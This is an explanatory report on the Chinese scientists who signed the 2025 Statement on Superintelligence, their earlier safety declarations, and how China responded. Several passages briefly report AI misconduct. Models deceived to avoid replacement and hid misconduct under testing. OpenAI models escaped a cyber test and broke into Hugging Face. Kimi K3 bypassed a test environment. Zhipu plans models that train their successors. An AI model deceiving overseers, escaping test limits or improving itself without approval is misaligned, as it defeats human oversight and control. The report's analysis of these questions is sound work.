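# The Chinese scientists who signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

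## What does the Statement say, and who in China signed it?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Superintelligence here means artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built such a system when the Statement appeared, but several leading AI companies had said they intended to. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit founded in 2014, released the Statement on 22 October 2025 and invited the public to sign it online.

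Early press reports led with Western names, but three well-known people in Chinese AI also signed: Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Zhang Ya-Qin, also at Tsinghua and a former president of the internet company Baidu; and Zhang Peng, who runs the AI developer Zhipu. It matters who signed in China, and exactly what they signed, because China and the United States lead the world in AI, and a prohibition that held in only one of them would leave the other free to continue.

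### One sentence, two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and the public also strongly supports the work, which FLI calls "public buy-in".

The Statement calls for a prohibition that stays in place until both conditions are met. Signing it does not commit a scientist to supporting superintelligence after that. The first condition is strict because scientists would have to agree that the work *will be* done safely, which depends on how developers behave as well as on technique. A scientist could believe that a safe method exists and still withhold agreement because they expect companies in a race not to use it.

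The Statement leaves much else undefined. FLI did not specify who would decide whether a scientific consensus exists, which scientists count, or how many could dissent before the consensus was no longer "broad". "Public buy-in" could mean a favourable opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the public could be one country's or the whole world's. The Statement also does not specify who would impose or enforce the prohibition, or at what point ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence. FLI's March 2023 letter was more specific on some of these points. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Critics of the new Statement objected to its lack of detail, according to the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which is published by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that organised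 its own statement on extinction risk in 2023.

In a short note above the sentence, FLI says it wants to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A short, loosely worded text suits that aim because people who would disagree over any particular treaty can all sign it. The note also lists the worries behind the call, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and possible human extinction, but the sentence itself doesn't mention them. Someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who expects extinction can therefore sign the same text, and a signature doesn't show which concern the signatory holds.

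Supporters of the Statement interpret the word "prohibition" differently. FLI's launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who signed the Statement. Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. (The release's web page is now dated 27 March 2026, which is not the launch date.)

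Russell's reading fits the first condition well but the second poorly, because public support is not a safety measure. If most people opposed a system that every scientist thought safe, the prohibition would remain. Still, his reading shows how someone could sign without seeing themselves as an opponent of advanced AI, which may matter for signatories who build AI or train the people who do.

### The launch, the poll and the count

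O'Brien (2025), reporting for the Associated Press on the day of the launch, described the signatories as politically and geographically diverse and their letter as aimed at three American companies, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

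Alongside the Statement, FLI released an opinion poll relevant to the second condition. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The reported margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. Respondents received a description of "superhuman AI" that was close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. The description also mentioned that Meta and OpenAI meant to build such AI, that proponents promise enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

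The headline figure of 64% who did not want superhuman AI under current conditions combines two answers. Some 30% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The 34% roughly share the Statement's position, while the 30% go further. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports the two answers separately, but in the press release Hardin describes the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety.

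The other figure FLI publicised was the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". FLI describes this as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development, and Tegmark used it to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because Bryson Gillette put 16% of adults in a "bought in" group, which includes those content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, and classed another 16% as ambiguous. The poll is decent evidence that Americans are wary of superintelligence when someone explains it to them, but it is less clear how firmly they hold that view, since the subject was new to many of them. The poll also covered only US adults, so it is not evidence of public buy-in in China.

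Respondents were also asked who should decide whether and how to develop such systems, a question the Statement leaves open. They put international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second, and the companies fourth.

The number of signatures depends on the date. On the evening of 22 October, Hong Kong time, RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reported more than 700, and other launch reports gave more than 800. These were mostly the prominent people whose names the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced. Once the public could sign, the total passed 15,000 the same day. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives almost 65,000 in its text, despite its headline.

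Two later totals, both from FLI, look contradictory. The Statement's own website has shown 71,390 signatures, while a list of open letters on FLI's main site shows 134,015. The likeliest explanation is that the smaller number is simply older. It sits just above the October total, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence, give more than 130,000 by 5 February 2026, citing the Chinese-language version of the Statement's website. The larger number dates from late March 2026 or after, since the same list includes a declaration of 24 March. If so, signatures nearly doubled between the autumn and February and then almost stopped. (The list also dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its public release.)

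The total of 71,390 includes 5,000 people who signed a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō rather than signing on FLI's site. On launch day, plex (2025) guessed in *Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that signing through Ekō involved lighter checks. For the Chinese signatories, whether particular names are genuine matters much more than the total.

### The Chinese names

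Hardin's press release names more than twenty signatories, none of them Chinese. The Chinese signatories' names come from other sources, and the evidence differs from person to person.

- **Andrew Yao** won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and is a professor at Tsinghua. FLI named him in its October newsletter beside Bengio, Russell and Hinton.
- **Zhang Ya-Qin** directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a South Korean report on the launch, names him and Yao as signatories.
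- **Zhang Peng** is chief executive of Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. FLI's newsletter lists him, in Western order as Peng Zhang, among the AI company executives who signed.

Zhang Peng's signature has a second source. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight AI developers by who had endorsed the Statement. It found six current employees at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them in corporate leadership. It found nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese company Zhipu, was the only one of the eight chief executives to have signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. His signature does not show what Zhipu did afterwards.

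Names on a Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter need some checking, because forged signatures appeared on the 2023 one. FLI says every published signature now goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only after also contacting the person directly or linking to a public declaration that they signed. The basic checks would catch a crude forgery, but an email check proves little more than control of an address.

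Yao's and Zhang Peng's signatures look genuine. FLI advertised both in its newsletter, and its recent trouble with forgeries gave it good reason to check them first. The evidence for Zhang Ya-Qin's signature is a little weaker because it comes from press reports. But signing would fit his record. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, he, Yao, Bengio and Russell initiated the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. The other three all signed the Statement, so it would not be surprising if he did too.

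Two other Chinese scientists often come up in this connection, but neither should be listed as a signatory without better evidence. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is probably the Chinese researcher most outspoken about extinction risk. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), records his signatures on FLI's 2023 letter and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but not on the 2025 Statement. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains an interview with him prompted by the Statement, in which neither he nor the editors say that he signed it. The same caution applies to Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of AI governance whom MIRI also quotes on the need for international coordination. Other people in China may well be among the more than 130,000 signatories, but there is evidence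 only for Yao and the two Zhangs.

### Did they explain themselves?

As far as is known, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Peng have not publicly explained why they signed. Many Western signatories did give reasons. Hardin's release quotes eleven of them, including Bengio, who wants scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, and the actor Stephen Fry, who sees no need for superintelligence.

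Chinese scientists have explained such signatures before. When Zeng Yi signed FLI's 2023 letter, Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, asked him why a six-month pause was necessary. Zeng answered that generative AI was developing fast enough to turn potential risks into real ones within weeks, while companies rushed into large models and few of them talked about prevention. He added that six months would not be enough to think the risks through. China Daily's interview shows that state media could still discuss a prohibition on superintelligence in February 2026. The three men's silence therefore does not necessarily mean that they could not discuss the subject, but their motives can only be inferred.

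Yao's reasons for signing are fairly easy to infer. According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025, four months before the launch, that large models will deceive people once the models become intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. Someone who believes that has an obvious reason to want scientific agreement on control before anyone builds something far more capable. His remark is evidence of what he feared, but it came too early to settle whether he wants a legal prohibition, prefers Russell's milder reading, or mainly wanted to support colleagues he had worked with for two years.

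Zhang Peng's position is harder to interpret. On 30 September 2025, about three weeks before the launch, he told reporters that artificial superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects. According to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025), he also thought the concept too vague to tie to a particular date. The Statement defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a system that surpasses them only in some respects would not qualify. If Zhang Peng had this distinction in mind when he signed, he could support the prohibition and expect it not to affect anything his company was likely to build before 2030.

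## What standing do the signatories have in China, and what was new in their signing?

Of the three, Andrew Yao has the most standing in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes him as the country's only Turing Award winner. President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Tsinghua University lists him as dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence. The institute runs the "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme whose graduates go on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions, so a prohibition on superintelligence could well apply to people he trained.

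Yao has also bluntly warned Chinese audiences about the danger. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

### CnAISDA and the limits of influence

Yao's closest link to the state is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which he helped to build. According to Singer and colleagues, a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart to the government AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several of them became more receptive to the idea in response to comments from FLI's president, Max Tegmark. A month later, the Communist Party leadership gave them an opportunity by adopting the goal of a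 system for supervising AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become China's counterpart until CnAISDA was launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is also dean, co-hosted the launch.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test AI models. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff or budget, and its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name.

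Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted CnAISDA, wrote that the network had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which department backed it. They suspect that Beijing supported the network mostly to gain a seat in global discussions, and less out of fear of a catastrophe. If so, the network gives Yao a recognised platform, but Beijing's support is weak evidence that the leadership shares his fears.

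Zhang Ya-Qin is known more for his work in industry. He was president of Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, and then became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio of the evidence on AI risks. Singer and colleagues do not include him among the notable figures who built CnAISDA.

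Neither Yao nor Zhang has authority over state policy. China's AI rules come from government bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and neither man runs one. Chinese leaders take advice from academics, and Singer and colleagues describe universities as a main channel for policy ideas, but leaders can ignore that advice. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who are both in the CnAISDA circle, have closer government ties than Yao. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. There is no evidence that either Fu or Xue signed the Statement.

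### What they had already asked for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety issued the first declaration in the series, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin, his Tsinghua colleague Zhan Xianyuan, and Zeng Yi. Yao was not among them.

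Yao's name appears from October 2023, when the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met near Oxford. The joint statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley released as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), was far more detailed. The signatories wanted governments to:

- register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
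- monitor large data centres and require independent audits of the most advanced developers;
- set "red lines" and order the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one.

They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that the models would not cross a red line. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, published the text in Chinese, including its warning that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades.

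A second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, specified five red lines, which the Oxford group had not done. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to replicate or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers about any of this. Countries would enforce the lines at home, and those that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The aim was to prevent the development and deployment of systems that crossed the lines. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic.

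Two months later Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan joined 22 others in publishing a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, which Tsinghua SPPM's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) reprints in English and Chinese. They repeated the demands for audits and safety spending and added the "safety case", a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe. They wanted rules that would tighten automatically as AI reached certain levels of capability. For exceptionally capable systems, they wrote, governments must be ready to license development and to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections exist. This amounts to a conditional prohibition, proposed seventeen months before the Statement.

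The Chinese version of that passage is milder. "License" is translated as a word closer to "manage", "halt" as "pause", and the clause about waiting for adequate protections is missing. This may well be careless translation, since the same version also drops a demand for whistleblower protection, but Chinese readers got a weaker proposal than the one Yao and Zhang put their names to.

In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS group turned to international institutions. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) gives the full statement. It proposes that countries agree on emergency plans in advance, and it calls for research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI. States could also require independent experts to approve a safety case before a developer continued training a powerful model. In the longer term, the group wanted states to build an international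 regime to "prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks".

The worry had become more specific by June 2025, when Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. IDAIS met in Shanghai in July to discuss that risk. The scientists argued that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety testing, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Tegmark among the Shanghai signatories. Yao and Zhang signed the Statement three months later.

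### A step further, or the same demand again?

The Statement added little on proof of safety. Since the Oxford meeting, Yao and Zhang had wanted developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it and, for the most advanced systems, during training. The Venice signatories had described a safety case as something that "would convince the scientific community", which is close to the Statement's condition of broad scientific consensus. The idea of preventing development altogether was not new to them either.

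The signatories did change what they asked governments to prohibit. The red lines concern particular abilities and behaviour. In principle, a company could respect all five and still build a system that outperforms every human at every task, as long as the system did not seek power, deceive its makers or do anything else on the list. The Statement would prohibit that system until both conditions were met, however well it behaved. The difference is smaller in practice, because a system better than all humans at essentially everything could presumably also design weapons and run cyberattacks. Its developer would need very reliable safeguards to stay within the red lines, and the Beijing signatories already wanted developers to prove they had such safeguards.

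The clearest new element is the condition of strong public buy-in. Under the earlier declarations, the decision lay with regulators, auditors and independent experts, and the public had no veto. Yao and Zhang may simply have accepted the condition along with the rest of the statement, since neither is known to have campaigned for it.

The Statement also calls for less in one respect, because it drops earlier calls for registration, audits, safety cases and research funding. Unlike the Science paper, it doesn't show officials where to start. The IDAIS texts came out of closed meetings of experts, who on several occasions took them directly to policymakers, while the Statement was a public campaign by a US advocacy group, with celebrities and politicians among its signatories.

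Signing the Statement was a modest step for the two professors. They restated a position on safety that they had held since 2023, in blunter and broader terms, and accepted a condition about public consent that was new to them.

What they signed next supports this reading. The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the declaration. It is about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories expected that, within a year, non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had had before. They asked for:

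- testing before release, and delayed release for models with dangerous cyber abilities, under a legal agreement and not voluntary promises alone;
- identity checks for people who use the most dangerous capabilities;
- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material.

They singled out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. Yao and Zhang signed the declaration six months after the Statement, but it does not repeat the Statement's call to prohibit superintelligence, and it mentions loss of control only as one of the risks ahead. The omission does not amount to a retreat, because the meeting had a different subject and cyberattacks were the more urgent problem. Still, Yao and Zhang had a prominent platform there on which they could have repeated the call.

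### Zhang Peng and the self-training model

A prohibition could hurt Zhang Peng much more than it would hurt two professors. His company, Zhipu, grew out of a Tsinghua research group in 2019 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) describes it as the world's first listed company centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work.

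Zhang had made similar commitments before. He signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join an international pledge by developers to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Still, he was the only chief executive of a company in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies to sign the Statement.

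The month before, according to Reuters, he had predicted that AI in 2030 would probably still fall "far short in many areas", which suggests that he did not expect the prohibition to affect his company soon.

Zhipu's plans have since become more ambitious. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance" among his four technical priorities. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces them, a critical path to AGI and said it would create new risks for human oversight.

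Zhipu explained what it means by "fully self-training" in a notice to investors in September 2026, when it raised about US$5 billion. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, a Chinese report on the notice, describes a loop in which each generation of GLM, Zhipu's series of models, trains in an environment that the previous generation built. The loop has three parts:

- **Data.** Models produce and filter training data by playing against one another, running checks and reviewing each other's output. People inspect samples.
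- **Tasks.** AI agents turn real work into training exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers.
- **Infrastructure.** The model helps to improve the software on which it trains and runs.

About 60% of the proceeds will go to the next GLM model, the self-training system and computing capacity. Zhipu would need much of the computing capacity anyway, so 量子位 overstates when it presents the whole 60% as money for recursive self-improvement.

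There is a reasonable case that this conflicts with Zhang's signature. The Statement would prohibit the *development* of superintelligence, and a loop in which each model builds a better one is among the most obvious ways to develop it. If the loop worked well, Zhipu might not know in advance how capable the models would become.

On the other reading, there is no conflict so far. The Statement would prohibit superintelligence, not the method of self-training, and Zhipu doesn't claim to be close to superintelligence. National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that at its half-year results in August 2026, Zhipu put self-evolving AI last of five stages and placed itself between the second, coding, and the third and fourth. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the fundraising, found that no AI company had achieved full self-training and that people still set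 the goals and limits in every existing version. Zhang could also believe that superintelligence should be illegal for everyone without believing that Zhipu should stop alone.

This second reading seems to fit the Statement better, but it does not settle the question of the earlier promise. The first Beijing red line, which Zhang signed in 2024, prohibits AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Tang did not sign in Beijing, but he signed the Venice statement, under which developers must show that their systems will not cross such lines.

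A self-training GLM could stay within that rule if people approved each round and took a real part in it. Spot checks on the data would be little assistance, and Zhipu's managers want to go further. According to 字母榜, they told investors in August that the greatest challenge is whether the model can judge for itself when to stop training and can correct its own errors. If a future GLM could train a more capable successor without anyone's approval, Zhipu would have broken the rule its chief executive signed in Beijing, even if the successor fell well short of superintelligence.

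## How was it received in China, and did policy move?

Chinese readers could learn about the Statement and its Chinese signatories on the day it came out. The technology desk of Phoenix, a Chinese news site, put Baidu's former president in its headline and named Andrew Yao in the story, which at least one other site reposted. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, instead led with Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, and described the signatories as calling for an end to the development of superintelligence.

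Later Chinese discussion was mostly about superintelligence and loss of control in general. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, published two issues covering the weeks after the launch, and neither mentions the Statement. The editors mainly choose Chinese official documents, standards, technical papers and essays by policy experts, so an American open letter is outside their usual range. But they would probably have reported an official Chinese reply, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none in October or November 2025. It does not show what Chinese scientists or the public thought.

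### The People's Daily dialogue

The fullest Chinese discussion of the Statement appeared on 9 January 2026 in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence", 2026), the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei interviewed Zeng Yi. Peng began with the Statement, saying that since October many scientists and well-known figures in politics and business had signed a call to put off developing superintelligence, and asked why. He did not say who had organised it or that any of the signatories were Chinese.

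Zeng first distinguished AGI, which he described as a tool with many uses, from superintelligence, which he said would come close to being alive and have its own consciousness. The Statement's definition of superintelligence does not mention consciousness, so someone who doubts that machines can be conscious could disagree with Zeng and still sign.

Most of his argument does not depend on consciousness, though. His main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from human values. Even a small difference could be catastrophic in a superintelligent system, because its abilities would magnify the effects. Zeng expects such differences because models learn from online data, which includes a lot of bad human behaviour. He also mentions research in which leading language models used deception to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they recognised that they were being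 tested. If models can do that, good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence that a model is safe, and scientists will find it hard to reach the consensus on safety that the Statement calls for.

Peng objected that societies have eventually learned to manage every major technology. Zeng replied that no earlier tool could think independently or exceed human intelligence, so history is a poor guide. He wanted governments to prepare before any damage occurred.

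Zeng was fairly confident that repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with today's problems, such as leaks of private data or false information. But he thought a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would very probably fail for superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers like those they preferred. He did not explain in the interview why it would fail, but a common reason given is that people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand. He hoped that a superintelligent system would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. This is more an aspiration than a method, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that it had worked.

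Zeng wanted an international body with the power to act, but he did not ask for a prohibition. He called safety the "first principle" of developing superintelligence, which assumes that somebody will develop it. He concluded that it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to rush humanity into ruin.

Both men placed most of the responsibility on other countries. Peng said some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence with "the accelerator pressed to the floor". Zeng said that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty to prevent reckless development, and he recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. Neither mentioned Chinese developers such as Zhipu.

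### Prohibit, or put off?

Phoenix described the Statement using 禁止, the plain Chinese equivalent of "prohibit". People's Daily used 暂缓, "put off", which does not imply a law and suggests the work will go ahead later. When China Daily published English excerpts from the dialogue on 12 February, its editors referred to a call for a temporary "prohibition" and put that word in quotation marks.

The softer versions have some basis, because the Statement sets conditions under which the prohibition would end. But those conditions might never be met, so "temporary" goes beyond the text. People's Daily and China Daily also did not say what the conditions were. There is no evidence that anyone ordered the softer wording. A journalist might have thought "put off" was a fair summary.

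China Daily's editors also cut Peng's questions, including the remark about the accelerator, and the research on deceptive models. Zeng had singled out developed countries, but the English version refers to countries "with advanced AI technologies", which also describes China. Foreign readers therefore got a less accusatory text, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. The *Macau Post Daily* reprinted it later that month.

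Zeng has continued to speak publicly about extinction. In July 2026, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's news report *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

Some Chinese scholars distrust the idea of superintelligence. In June 2025, before the Statement, Fudan University reported a talk by Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University, who called superintelligence research a "dangerous fantasy" and AGI a marketing ploy by technology companies. He still wanted limits on AI's growth, so a sceptic like Liu could end up near the Statement's position for different reasons. Yang Qingfeng, a Fudan philosopher, disagreed with colleagues who dismiss superintelligence as new rhetoric. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), he argued that they overlook its philosophical importance and that it might help solve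 problems about the nature of existence.

### What policy advisers proposed in November 2025

On 24 November 2025, about a month after the Statement, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a 58-page report on AI safety. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has a central role in setting China's AI standards, so its priorities are a better guide to policy than a newspaper interview. According to *AI Safety in China*, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over AGI scored very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity, which made it a medium-to-low priority. Data leaks by chatbots in some industries ranked higher because they were much more likely.

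This method almost guarantees that result, because a danger ranks higher as it becomes more likely, whereas the argument for a prohibition is that governments must act before the dangerous system exists. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but it tested for a danger that already existed. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk.

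Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took a position much closer to the Statement's. In an essay covered in the same issue of the newsletter, he argued that China needs a comprehensive AI law, followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Like the Statement's supporters, he cited leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival.

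However, his proposal reverses the Statement's default by letting developers continue until the State Council stops them. He wanted strict criteria for using this power so that officials could not abuse it.

Either approach would be a large change for Chinese law. Zhou and other Chinese specialists, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, had recently explained in *Science* that China mainly regulates companies that provide AI services and exempts scientific research. A prohibition on development would cover research that is now exempt. Zhou's safety valve depended on a comprehensive law that China did not have, and he acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs one.

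A committee of the World Internet Conference made a third proposal that month. The Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator, organises the conference. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the committee's report. They proposed international emergency procedures under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models once a catastrophic risk had appeared. Official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI's editors concluded that experts, and not yet the top leadership, were driving this discussion.

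### Loss of control reaches Xi Jinping

Chinese regulators had taken up loss of control over AI before the Statement. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this concern to an AI safety framework that China released in September 2024 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. An expanded version in September 2025, a month before FLI launched its campaign, added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

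The regulators then applied the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Guidelines issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping warned about losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In January, he had warned the Politburo about losing control of future technologies in general. At the conference, he said that AI should always remain under human control and called for new laws, risk-monitoring systems and emergency procedures.

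It is less clear what he meant by control. Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees no clear sign that China's leaders worry about misalignment in the way international safety researchers do. Her evidence includes Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), an essay on keeping technology a human tool that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published that week. She thinks the essay suggests a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power.

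A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”*, published on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will escape control completely. Hinton signed the Statement, but Zhong did not mention it and took the figure from Hinton's July 2025 appearance in Shanghai.

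Zhong insisted that the answer must never be to refuse to develop and use AI, and argued that governments should regulate it faster while development continues. This does not strictly contradict the Statement, which would prohibit only superintelligence, but it leaves little room for a campaign whose main demand is to stop. Zhong also blamed the break-in on America's market-led approach and its neglect of safety. That explanation looked incomplete by August, when, according to the Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

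### September: no to an American slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down. He wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them.

Beijing's reply was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony in AI. The foreign ministry also objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers with similar complaints. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator,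 said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

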